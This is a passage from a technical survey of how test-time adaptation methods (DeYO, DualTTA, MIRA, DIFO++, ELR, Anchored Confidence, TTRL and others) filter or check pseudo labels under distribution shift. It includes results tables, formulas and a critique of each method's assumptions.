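| SENTRY | 63.2 | 15.8 | 85.8 | 60.9 |
| DeYO | 78.2 | 67.4 | 87.4 | 73.9 |

Of the methods compared, only DeYO improved worst-group accuracy on either dataset. Tent, EATA and SAR all lowered it. On Waterbirds, selecting images by PLPD alone worked even better than using both PLPD and entropy, which fits the earlier finding that low entropy was misleading in the worst group.

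These datasets suit the test unusually well because shape determines the label and the spurious feature survives shuffling. DeYO also used different settings for them than for other data. Its PLPD threshold was 0.5, which an image can pass only if shuffling changes its predicted label. Because so few Waterbirds images passed, DeYO used a learning rate five times as high on that dataset.

PLPD measures how much a prediction depends on shape, not whether it is correct. If a model labels a truck "car" because of its outline, shuffling the image will lower the probability of "car", and the wrong label will pass the filter.

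### How many of DeYO's labels are correct

On ImageNet-C, the advantage is smaller. With a ResNet-50 and the most severe corruptions, DeYO reached 48.6% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for EATA, 43.1% for Tent and 18.0% without adaptation. The paper also measured the accuracy of the pseudo labels before adaptation on 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, which it divided by entropy and PLPD:

| Entropy | PLPD | Images | Correct labels (%) |
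|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 42,095 | 9.9 |
| High | High | 1,513 | 33.7 |
| Low | Low | 1,426 | 33.5 |
| Low | High | 4,966 | 49.1 |

Based on these figures, an entropy filter alone would keep 6,392 images with 45.6% of their labels correct, and a PLPD filter alone would keep 6,479 with 45.5% correct, so the two signals are about equally useful here. Combining them raises the share of correct labels by 3.5 percentage points, but more of the remaining labels are still wrong than correct.

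The filters also account for less of DeYO's gain than the weights do. Adding both filters to Tent raised average accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%, while adding both weights without any filter raised it to 47.1%.

DeYO can also be unstable. On streams that present one class at a time, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation (which doesn't depend on batch statistics) averaged 43.9% accuracy with DeYO and 36.3% with SAR. On zoom blur, however, DeYO's accuracy was 13.2%, compared with 24.9% without adaptation. On fog, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 27 points across runs.

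### Combining stability and sensitivity

In *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that only about 60–70% of the pseudo labels were correct for the images DeYO selected on four datasets. Their method, DualTTA, adds a stability test to the shuffling test. For the stability test, DualTTA changes the image's style by randomly shifting the means and standard deviations of an early layer's features. These statistics reflect colour, contrast and texture. The remaining layers then predict from the altered features.

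It then sorts images by how far each change lowers the probability of the pseudo label:

- An image is "likely correct" if shuffling lowers the probability by more than 0.4 and the style change lowers it by less than 0.7. Training lowers the entropy of its prediction.
- An image is "likely incorrect" if shuffling lowers the probability by less than 0.4 and the style change lowers it by more than 0.7. Training raises the entropy of its prediction.
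- All other images are left out of training.

A probability can't fall by more than 0.7 unless it starts above 0.7, so the "likely incorrect" group contains only fairly confident predictions, which a confidence threshold tends to keep.

Nguyen and colleagues report how much of each test set a method uses and how much it uses correctly, by reinforcing a correct label or, for DualTTA, weakening a wrong one. The last column for each dataset below is the second figure divided by the first.

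| Method | Office-Home: images used (%) | Of these, right direction (%) | ImageNet-C: images used (%) | Of these, right direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 29.7 | 49 | 11.7 | 60 |
| SAR | 31.8 | 59 | 13.1 | 63 |
| DeYO | 31.7 | 63 | 13.7 | 67 |
| DualTTA | 42.6 | 79 | 25.8 | 77 |

For the first three methods, the right-direction figure is the accuracy of the labels they keep. DualTTA's figure also counts wrong labels that it correctly weakens, so it isn't directly comparable. On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of the labels in DualTTA's "likely correct" group were correct, only slightly better than DeYO's overall 67%.

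In the "likely incorrect" group, 82% of the labels were wrong, but most labels are wrong under this much noise. Without adaptation, a Vision Transformer was wrong on 64% of the impulse-noise images and a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on 78%. Depending on the network, the group may not be much worse than a random selection, and raising the entropy of its correct predictions probably does some harm.

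The next table gives DualTTA's accuracy in per cent. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes.

| Test | No adaptation | EATA | DeYO | DualTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, worst group | 20.1 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 62.9 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| PACS | 72.3 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 76.0 |
| Office-Home | 59.1 | 52.3 | 59.1 | 61.5 |
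| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 0.8 | 41.9 | 41.3 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50, group normalisation | 31.4 | 45.4 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C, Vision Transformer | 39.8 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 63.0 |

DualTTA beat DeYO on every row, but EATA beat both on the ResNet-50 with group normalisation. With that network, DualTTA did worse than no adaptation on zoom blur, snow, frost and fog. On Office-Home, plain Tent, which uses every image, reached 61.1%, so the two extra tests gained only 0.4 points. The 0.8% in the fifth row is far below the 18.0% in the DeYO paper, so the setups must differ and absolute figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

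Raising entropy on likely errors helped modestly. Without this step, DualTTA's accuracy fell by 1.5 points on ColoredMNIST, 0.5 on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home. A similar step raised EATA's accuracy on Office-Home from 52.3% to 55.7%, still below the unadapted model's accuracy.

### Classes that depend on texture

Shuffling is a poor test for objects that people and models recognise by their texture. A picture of a honeycomb still looks like honeycomb after shuffling. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 before shuffling and 0.90 after. The image's PLPD is 0.05, so DeYO discards it. If this happens to most honeycomb images, the filter removes most of a class that the model classifies well.

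DualTTA could make a worse mistake by training the model away from the correct label. If a style change lowered the probability by 0.75, from 0.95 to 0.20, DualTTA would classify the honeycomb as "likely incorrect". Such a large fall is plausible because changing the style also changes the texture the prediction depends on.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that some images in PACS and Office-Home depend on texture or fine detail, and that shuffling may fail to filter out unreliable labels there. Their ablation supports this:

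| Tests used | ColoredMNIST (%) | PACS (%) | Office-Home (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82.1 | 76.0 | 61.5 |
| Style change only | 74.6 | 75.8 | 61.2 |
| Shuffling only | 79.2 | 74.5 | 59.7 |

The shuffling test added 7.5 points on ColoredMNIST, where shape determines the class, but only 0.2 to 0.3 points on the two datasets where style changes, and the style test was more useful on those. The best test therefore depends on which features have shifted, so choosing it requires some knowledge of the target.

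### Perturbing the last layer

MIRA, from November 2026, tests agreement among perturbed copies of a single model. Kim and colleagues add random Gaussian noise to the weights of the final layer to make 300 slightly different classifiers. The image's features stay the same, so the network computes them only once.

MIRA measures disagreement by mutual information (MI), the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For $M$ perturbed classifiers with outputs $p^{(m)}$,

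$$\mathrm{MI}(x)=H\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p^{(m)}(x)\Bigr)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H\bigl(p^{(m)}(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose two classifiers output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each output has an entropy of 0.325, and their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of 0.693, so the MI is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both classifiers output (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the MI is 0. MI thus separates predictions that change under perturbation from those that are consistently uncertain.

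The classifiers never disagree if the noise is too weak, and their predictions become meaningless if it is too strong. MIRA therefore tries 16 noise levels for each batch and looks for the lowest one that produces noticeable MI while at least 90% of the individual predictions match the class of the average prediction. On ImageNet-C, almost no batches had a level that met both conditions, so MI alone determined the choice.

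MIRA then minimises entropy with weights proportional to $e^{-4\,\mathrm{MI}}$ times the confidence of the average prediction. In the example, the unstable prediction gets 23% as much weight as the stable one.

Kim and colleagues added MIRA to four adaptation methods. On ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, it raised Tent's accuracy from 36.6% to 39.5% and EATA's from 40.0% to 43.2%, and it lowered calibration error for all four. Among batches with similar entropy, those with high MI tended to be less accurate, so MI contains information that entropy doesn't.

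Still, most of MIRA's accuracy gain seems to come from something other than the weights. In an ablation with a ResNet-34, Tent reached 34.2%, and doubling its loss raised that to 36.6%. MIRA's objective reached 36.4% without the weights and 37.0% with them. When Kim and colleagues equalised the size of the updates on two CIFAR datasets, the weights added only 0.28 and 0.04 points.

The one-dimensional example with shifted classes shows why this test can miss confident errors. Take two negative inputs, one at $-1$ with the correct label and one at 1 with the wrong label. Their scores are $-4$ and 4, so both have a confidence of 0.982. If the weight and bias each receive independent noise with standard deviation 1, the chance that either label flips is

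$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4}{\sqrt{1^2+1}}\right)\approx 0.002$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The correct and wrong labels are equally stable, so no amount of noise can tell them apart. The perturbed classifiers all use the same features and stay close to the same boundary, and so they share its errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't prove correctness and that their method can't fully correct severe misalignment of the features.

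### Guidance from a vision-language model

A model with different training is more likely to make different mistakes. Tang and colleagues use CLIP to guide a target model that starts from the source model. In each pass through the target data, their DIFO++ method alternates between two steps:

1. It tunes CLIP's text prompts so that CLIP's predictions and the target model's predictions carry as much information about each other as possible. CLIP's own weights stay fixed.
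2. It trains the target model on images with high entropy relative to a running reference for the same image. The training signal includes a weighted average of the two models' predictions, in which CLIP's usually gets about 90% of the weight.

In the second step, DIFO++ favours the two most probable classes in the average instead of only the top one. Tang and colleagues reason that the top class may be wrong, but the true class is likely to be among the top few.

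They also tested CLIP alone and a simple average of CLIP and the source model, without adaptation. These results give indirect evidence on whether the two models make the same errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Office-31 contains images of office objects from three sources.

| Dataset | Source model | CLIP | Average of the two | DIFO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 92.8 |
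| Office-Home | 59.2 | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.5 |
| VisDA-2017 | 49.2 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 90.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 81.9 |

On Office-31, averaging two models with nearly equal accuracy raises accuracy by more than seven points. Averaging would gain nothing if the models always made the same mistakes, so many of their errors must differ. On VisDA-2017, the average is slightly worse than CLIP alone, probably because the source model is much weaker.

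CLIP's guidance also made the high-confidence labels more accurate, as the averages given earlier showed. The two Office-Home pairs behind those averages differ noticeably:

| Pair and method | All pseudo labels correct (%) | High-confidence subset correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art to Clip Art, SHOT | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Art to Clip Art, DIFO++ | 66.0 | 84.7 |
| Clip Art to Art, SHOT | 68.9 | 72.2 |
| Clip Art to Art, DIFO++ | 80.1 | 89.7 |

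The earlier odds formula implies that on Art to Clip Art, correct labels entered SHOT's high-confidence subset at only 1.1 times the rate of wrong ones. With DIFO++ the ratio was 2.9, but about 15% of the confident labels were still wrong. CLIP, the second model, is also least accurate on clip art, at 59.8%, so it helps least there.

The two models also become less independent during adaptation. The first step tunes CLIP to agree more with the target model, and the second trains the target model partly on CLIP's predictions. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct late in training than at the start.

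Broad pretraining doesn't guarantee good results for every class either. When Tang and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder as the feature extractor for TPDS, the method's accuracy on VisDA-2017 knives fell from 96.3% to 12.3%. CLIP's overall benefit on that dataset is also modest, since the best method without CLIP in the same comparison reached 89.6%, less than a point below DIFO++.

### Cost

The number of extra predictions largely determines the cost of these tests. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports the time to process 50,000 ImageNet-C images with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card:

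| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 72 |
| Tent | 86 |
| EATA | 97 |
| DeYO | 114 |
| SAR | 123 |
| MEMO | 30,818 |

DeYO shuffles only the images that pass its entropy filter, and each needs one extra prediction. Processing MEMO's 64 copies per image takes more than eight and a half hours in total, so using many predictions per image is impractical for most live streams.

MIRA's 300 classifiers need little computation because they share one set of features. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, MIRA took 1.8 times as long as the unadapted model, compared with 1.2 times for Tent, but it used 3.7 times the memory. Perturbing the last two layers instead of one made MIRA 39 times slower and improved accuracy by only 0.1 points.

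DIFO++ has to run CLIP alongside the target model for 15 passes through the data, so it can't be used on live streams in this form. After adaptation, the target model works without CLIP.

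## Checking a label against earlier predictions

During self-training, a model predicts labels for the same target inputs many times, so its earlier predictions can also be used to check a pseudo label. Keeping a running average of them takes much less computation than searching for neighbours or running a second model. The check is useful if the earlier predictions contain fewer errors than the current ones, or at least different errors.

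### The early-learning effect

Neural networks can memorise wrong labels, but they tend to do so late in training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) reports that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

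They prove that a linear classifier behaves the same way on two high-dimensional clusters. The explanation lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label:

1. At the start, this difference is about equally large for every example. Most labels are correct, so the average gradient moves the classifier towards the true boundary.
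2. As the classifier fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink. The gradients of the wrong labels grow, because the classifier now disagrees with them.
3. The wrong labels come to dominate training. With enough dimensions, the classifier can eventually fit all of them.

### Early-learning regularisation

Early-learning regularisation (ELR) tries to preserve what the model learned in the first phase. For each input, it stores a running average $t(x)$ of the model's output probabilities $p(x)$ and adds a term to the loss:

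$$t(x)\leftarrow\beta\,t(x)+(1-\beta)\,p(x),\qquad L=L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\log\bigl(1-p(x)\cdot t(x)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the given labels, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are hyperparameters. The extra term is lowest when the current output agrees with the past average.

Suppose a photograph of a truck has the wrong label "bus". The model currently gives each class a probability of 0.5, but its past average is 0.8 for "truck" and 0.2 for "bus". The cross-entropy gradient on the truck score is 0.5, which lowers the score, while the extra term's gradient is $-0.3\lambda$, which raises it. With $\lambda=1$, the total gradient is 0.2, so training still lowers the truck score, but more slowly. With $\lambda=3$, the truck score rises. If the past average were 0.8 for "bus", the same term would reinforce the wrong label.

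On CIFAR-10, ELR raised accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% label noise and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80% noise. But this noise was random, whereas a model's errors under distribution shift follow a pattern.

### Early learning under unbounded noise

Yi and colleagues prove that the early-learning effect can also occur when some inputs are certain to be mislabelled. Their Theorem 4.1 uses two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1. Each class has standard deviation $\sigma$. An input gets the wrong label whenever $y\,x^{\top}\mu\le r$, so the errors in each class are the inputs nearest to the other class or beyond it.

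The theorem requires $r<1$, which means that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, and a $\sigma$ below some constant. With enough data, there is then a time $T$ in training at which the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled inputs, judged by their true labels, is very likely to be at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{g(\sigma)^2}{200}\right),\qquad g(\sigma)=\frac{\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{1-r}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)}{2\sigma(1+2\sigma)}+\frac{e^{-(1-r)^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(1+2\sigma)}$$

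where erf is the error function. This bound approaches 1 as the clusters get tighter, but they have to be very tight for it to be useful. If 16% of the labels are wrong and the class centres are 20 standard deviations apart, it guarantees an accuracy of only 4.5%. At 100 standard deviations it guarantees 75%. The true accuracy may be much higher, so the theorem is better evidence that the effect can exist than a measure of its size.

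The theorem also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the two classes. In the one-dimensional example with shifted classes, where 42% of the labels are wrong, nearly all the errors fall in the negative class. A classifier that starts with zero weights and centred inputs still shows an early-learning effect in this example. Its first gradient step puts the boundary at 1.50, which gives 84.5% accuracy, and the boundary returns to 0 as the classifier fits the wrong labels. But self-training starts from the source classifier, whose predictions already match all the labels it produced. The first step of self-training moves the boundary slightly to the left, which lowers accuracy.

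Yi and colleagues observed an early rise in accuracy on real images, even though they started from the source model and kept its original pseudo labels. A deep network changes its features as it trains, so it isn't limited to moving one boundary. Updated normalisation statistics may also account for part of the rise.

The rise lasted only a few batches before the networks began to memorise the wrong labels, much sooner than with ordinary label noise. A method that corrected labels once per pass through the data therefore did much worse than ELR, which updates its averages with every batch. ELR also got worse at $\beta=0.99$, where the average changes very slowly.

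The next table shows its effect in Yi and colleagues' tests, as accuracy in per cent.

| Starting method | VisDA-2017 | VisDA-2017 with ELR | DomainNet | DomainNet with ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, not adapted | 46.6 | 74.6 | 61.0 | 73.8 |
| SHOT | 82.9 | 84.1 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| NRC | 85.4 | 85.8 | 76.4 | 79.4 |

The first row overstates ELR's contribution because it compares ELR plus self-training against no training. ELR also lowered accuracy on trucks, from 8.0% to 4.3% for the source model and from 58.2% to 48.2% for SHOT.

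### Anchored Confidence

ELR averages all past predictions, including those the model was unsure of. Anchored Confidence, the method of Joo and Klabjan, counts only the relatively confident ones. At each training step $m$ it does the following:

1. It updates a running average of the model's confidence, where $\bar c_m$ is the average confidence on the current batch and $\beta=0.9$:

$$\delta_m=\beta\,\delta_{m-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar c_m$$

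2. If the confidence for an input is above $\delta_m$, its predicted class gets one vote. Otherwise the prediction doesn't count.
3. The votes of each input so far, divided by their total, give a distribution $\bar f(x)$ over the classes.
4. The model trains on a smoothed label, which combines the current pseudo label, written as a vector $e_{\hat y}$ with a 1 for the predicted class, with the votes:

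$$\tilde y(x)=(1-\lambda)\,e_{\hat y(x)}+\lambda\,\bar f(x),\qquad\lambda=0.3$$

For example, an image of a truck might have this history:

| Step | Running average of confidence | Prediction | Confidence | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | truck | 0.70 | truck |
| 2 | 0.60 | truck | 0.66 | truck |
| 3 | 0.66 | bus | 0.58 | none |
| 4 | 0.71 | truck | 0.75 | truck |
| 5 | 0.75 | truck | 0.80 | truck |
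| 6 | 0.79 | bus | 0.85 | bus |

A fixed threshold of 0.95 would reject all six predictions. The votes are four to one for "truck", but the smoothed label still gives "bus" a weight of $0.7+0.3\times0.2=0.76$. With $\lambda=0.3$, this formula can never overturn the current label.

In their experiments, however, Joo and Klabjan used the raw vote counts without dividing them by the total. The weights are then $0.7+0.3\times1=1.0$ for "bus" and $0.3\times4=1.2$ for "truck", so training favours "truck". Past predictions count for more when an input has many confident ones, and if it has none, the model trains on its current label.

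Each prediction counts as a whole vote, whatever its exact confidence. Confidence keeps rising during self-training, so votes weighted by confidence would favour the latest predictions. Joo and Klabjan tried several such weighting schemes, and all did worse than equal votes. The method stores only the vote counts and the running average, and needs no extra predictions.

### The error bound for the vote

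Theorem 3.1 limits the chance that the class with the most votes is wrong. If an input has $Q$ votes with an average accuracy $\bar p$ above one half, and the votes are independent, this chance is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{Q}{2}\,\xi(\bar p)\right),\qquad \xi(z)=2z-1-\log(2z)$$

With 100 votes, the bound is 0.41 for an average accuracy of 0.6 and 0.04 for 0.7. Lowering it to 0.05 at an accuracy of 0.6 would take 339 votes. The bound is loose, since 100 independent votes with an accuracy of 0.6 fail to give a correct majority only about 3% of the time.

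A much bigger problem is that the predictions are not independent. Two versions of a model can agree on a wrong label, and self-training makes agreement likely because each version trains on labels from the one before. Niu and colleagues note that methods that average predictions over altered copies of an image have the same weakness.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If the correctness of any two votes has correlation $\rho$, the average of $Q$ votes is only as reliable as that of

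$$\frac{Q}{1+(Q-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to about nine, and with 0.5 to about two. Nine independent votes with an accuracy of 0.6 give a correct majority 73% of the time, compared with 97% for 100 votes.

Joo and Klabjan found that the vote was more accurate for images with a larger number of confident predictions, as the theorem implies. But images that often get confident predictions are probably easier to classify, so this result doesn't establish independence. They also counted the pseudo labels in each class over 100 passes through corrupted images, and the counts barely changed. That suggests that many errors persist, although individual labels could change while the totals stay the same.

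As with votes among neighbours, adding votes makes the majority less accurate when average accuracy is below one half. With two classes and an average accuracy of 0.4, the majority is right 27% of the time with nine independent votes and 2% with 100. Joo and Klabjan suggest raising the confidence threshold where accuracy is too low. That leaves fewer votes, and it works only if the more confident predictions are also more accurate.

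A second theorem covers the smoothed label, for a linear model under standard conditions. It shows that the trained model falls short of the best one by at most the sum of three terms. The first shrinks with more training, the second is proportional to the share of wrong pseudo labels, and the third reflects noise in the training steps. Within a round, smoothing with a well-chosen $\lambda$ reduces only the third term, but the better model should then produce fewer wrong labels in the next round. The best $\lambda$ depends on quantities that nobody can compute without labels, so the experiments used 0.3 throughout.

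### Results with and without past predictions

Joo and Klabjan compared Anchored Confidence with ELR, adding each to plain self-training and to NRC, the neighbour-based method. ELR used the best of five values of $\lambda$ for each dataset, which gave it an advantage. The corruption results are for severity 5 on ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Without past predictions | With ELR | With Anchored Confidence |
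|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA-2017, self-training | 67.8 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| VisDA-2017, NRC | 74.3 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| Office-Home, self-training | 61.6 | 63.0 | 63.9 |
| Office-Home, NRC | 63.9 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| All corruptions, self-training | 29.1 | 40.4 | 44.4 |
| Gaussian noise, self-training | 1.0 | 16.0 | 25.9 |
| Contrast, self-training | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.2 |
| Fog, self-training | 60.2 | 60.5 | 58.1 |

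The gains are largest where plain self-training fails. On Gaussian noise, the unadapted model's accuracy was 2.1%. Self-training halved it, while Anchored Confidence raised it to 25.9%. The theorem can hardly explain this gain, since most votes for most images must have been wrong at first. It seems more likely that the wrong votes were scattered across the thousand classes and that the model's features improved as it adapted.

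The corruption results aren't exceptional in absolute terms. The average of 44.4% is close to the 43.1% that Tent reached in the DeYO comparison and below EATA's 47.8%, although the two tests used slightly different sets of corruptions.

On VisDA-2017, self-training alone accounts for most of the improvement over the unadapted model's 38.7%, and the two kinds of history add three or four points. The larger gain with NRC needs some caution, because Joo and Klabjan's NRC baseline of 74.3% is far below the 85.9% in the original NRC paper and the 85.4% that Yi and colleagues report. Joo and Klabjan's baseline recognised only 30.2% of the aeroplanes. Anchored Confidence raised this to 95.8%, which accounts for more than half of the 9.4-point gain, so it may mainly have corrected an unusually poor run. Yi and colleagues started from a stronger NRC baseline and gained only 0.4 points with ELR.

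Some classes changed far more than the average:

| Class | Not adapted | Self-training | With ELR | With Anchored Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skateboards | 16.6 | 16.1 | 39.1 | 50.6 |
| Trucks | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| Knives | 5.8 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 85.9 |

Anchored Confidence did best on the two classes where self-training failed. On knives, self-training recovered from a very poor start on its own, and Anchored Confidence ended 13 points lower. Perhaps the many wrong early votes lowered its result, because the method never discards old votes.

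Using past predictions also did little for models that had already adapted by training on source and target data together. On Office-Home, further self-training lowered one such model's score from 69.2% to 67.3%. With Anchored Confidence, the score still fell, but only to 68.3%. A second model stayed at about 68.4% with Anchored Confidence and lost about a point with self-training alone.

### Reliance on the order of confidence

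Anchored Confidence doesn't require calibrated confidence. If a model becomes more confident about everything, the running average of its confidence rises too, so roughly the same predictions count. But the method assumes that predictions with above-average confidence are more often correct.

On average, more confident predictions are usually more likely to be correct. The AUC of 0.78 on VisDA-2017 supports this, and the ranking may also remain fairly stable during training. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports that repeated self-training of a language model preserved most of its ranking and mainly changed its temperature. By the fifth round, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about five percentage points. A relative threshold can handle such a change, although the result may not hold for images under distribution shift.

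Within a group, confident predictions can still be less accurate than the others, as they were in the worst group of Waterbirds. If a group's confident predictions are right 40% of the time and its other predictions 60% of the time, counting only the confident ones discards the better votes. With two classes and nine independent votes, the majority would be right 27% of the time using confident predictions and 73% using the others.

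The one-dimensional example has the same problem. If the threshold is the source classifier's average confidence on the shifted inputs, about 0.96, then 59% of the negative inputs get a vote for "positive" and only 4% get a vote for "negative". Joo and Klabjan assume pure covariate shift, so their theory doesn't cover this case. The assumption matters a lot in practice because nobody can rule this case out from unlabelled data.

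### Comparing the original and adapted models

Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, use only two points in a model's history, the original model and the current one. Their filter takes the class that the original model predicted and keeps the input only if the adapted model gives that class at least as high a probability:

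$$p^{\text{adapted}}_{\hat y_0}(x)\ \ge\ p^{\text{original}}_{\hat y_0}(x)$$

where $\hat y_0$ is the original model's prediction. An input whose probability rises from 0.60 to 0.70 passes, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.96 doesn't. A threshold of 0.95 would make the opposite choice in both cases.

Entropy minimisation is meant to raise the confidence of every prediction, but all inputs share the same weights, so an update for one input can lower the confidence of another. Lee and colleagues found that correct predictions of a class produced similar gradients, while the gradients from wrong predictions of that class were less similar to these. If most predictions are correct, their combined updates raise the confidence of other correct predictions and tend to lower that of wrong ones.

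After Tent had adapted through 50 rounds of corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, the change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.583 for the adapted model's confidence. The difference is large, but the long adaptation had probably damaged the confidence score.

They also adapted Tent with different filters. The labels kept by their filter were 85.5% accurate, compared with 63.7% for the best fixed confidence threshold and 60.0% for an entropy cut-off. But each filter produced a different model, and the model's overall accuracy was 82.7% with their filter and 62.9% with the fixed threshold. The labels their filter kept were therefore only about three points more accurate than all of its model's predictions, so its main benefit seems to be keeping the model accurate.

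The long-run results support this. The table gives the percentage error after one and 50 rounds of 15 corruptions each. TinyImageNet-C is a smaller version of ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 1 round | 50 rounds | CIFAR-100-C, 1 round | 50 rounds | TinyImageNet-C, 1 round | 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3 | 18.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| New normalisation statistics only | 14.5 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
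| Tent | 12.6 | 45.8 | 36.0 | 42.3 | 68.5 | 98.1 |
| Tent with the filter | 12.4 | 14.1 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 59.9 | 60.9 |

The filter prevented Tent's decline on all three datasets. After 50 rounds, however, Tent with the filter was at most about one point better than only replacing the normalisation statistics, which uses no pseudo labels.

Lee and colleagues also tested streams in which half of the images belonged to unfamiliar classes. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C, the filter cut Tent's error on the familiar classes from 85.2% to 15.8%. With SWR, another adaptation method, the error fell only from 90.6% to 72.6%. Tent took about 45% longer with the filter because the original model also has to process every input, but it was still faster than EATA.

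If adaptation changes a wrong label to the right one, the probability of the original class normally falls, so this filter drops the input. The model can still learn the correction through other inputs, but it doesn't train on the corrected label directly.

The filter also depends on the majority being right. In the one-dimensional example, entropy minimisation moves the boundary to the left. This raises the confidence for the wrongly labelled negative inputs and lowers it for the correctly labelled ones, so the filter keeps the wrong labels and drops the right ones. Lee and colleagues' loss also includes a term that favours balanced classes, which would push the boundary the other way here.

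### Stable labels and slowly changing teachers

*Barely-Supervised Learning* (Lucas, Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2022) applies a statistical test to the model's past predictions for each image. If the last 30 predictions, each made on a differently altered copy of the image, all agree, one can be about 95% confident that the model gives that label at least $1-3/30=90\%$ of the time. The test measures consistency and assumes that the most frequent label is correct. On STL-10 without a deliberate shift, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points with 40 labelled images and 1.1 points with 80, but did not raise it with 250.

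Recent methods combine stability and confidence in similar ways. *TecoPrompt* (2026), which tunes the prompts of vision-language models, replaces a label only after the new one has stayed the same for several passes and kept a high average confidence. *From the Inside Out* (2026) estimates pseudo labels for language models from current and past confidence scores, after correcting the past scores for changes in the model.

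Other methods average the model's weights instead of its predictions. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Geospatial Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses an averaged model to produce the labels for each new pass, which is meant to keep the labels from oscillating. *Robust Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation based on Curriculum Learning* (2025) starts with labels from the frozen source model and gradually switches to labels from an averaged model, because large early updates could make the model collapse.

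### Repeated views of the same object

A robot or car can collect predictions over time that differ for a better reason, because it sees the same object from new distances and angles. Ma, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Mobility Helps Learning*, use this in a method called MoCaFe:

1. A tracker groups the frames that show the same object.
2. The method measures how far each frame's class scores lie from the average of the object's other frames. It pools these differences over frames with similar entropy to estimate a variance for each entropy level.
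3. It averages the object's scores, weighting each frame by one over its variance. The top class becomes the label for every frame.
4. The model trains mostly on the frames that disagree with this label.

Suppose the score for "truck" is 1 below that for "bus" in a distant frame, with a variance of 4, and 2 above it in a close frame, with a variance of 1. The weights are 0.25 and 1, so the weighted average difference is 1.4 in favour of "truck". The model can then use the label from the close frame to learn to recognise the distant truck. Ma and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to about 20% over other adaptation methods on driving and robot data.

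The proof that the combined label has a smaller error bound than the best single frame assumes that the errors in the scores average out to zero. Its model of the scores includes a separate bias term for effects such as domain shift, but the proof sets that term to zero. If a shift raises the score for "bus" by the same amount in every frame, averaging more frames leaves that bias unchanged. The variance estimate can't reveal it either, because it measures only how much the frames disagree.

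## Language models trained on their own majority answers

A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. If its mistakes vary from one attempt to the next while its correct answers agree, the most common answer is more reliable than a single one. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the most common answer as a pseudo label.

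Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method for questions with short final answers, mostly in mathematics. One training step works like this:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to an unlabelled question, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo label.
3. The program picks 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo label and 0 otherwise.
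4. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more probable. The next time the question comes up, the updated model votes again.

Vote share, the fraction of votes that the top answer gets, serves as the confidence score. TTRL sets no threshold on it, so every question gets a label, even when the vote is badly split. The expected reward for a fixed label is the model's probability of giving that answer. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the generalised cross-entropy with $q=1$, so TTRL is closely related to the self-training used on images. The distribution shift here is to questions that are harder than those in the training data, or of a different kind.

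### The original results

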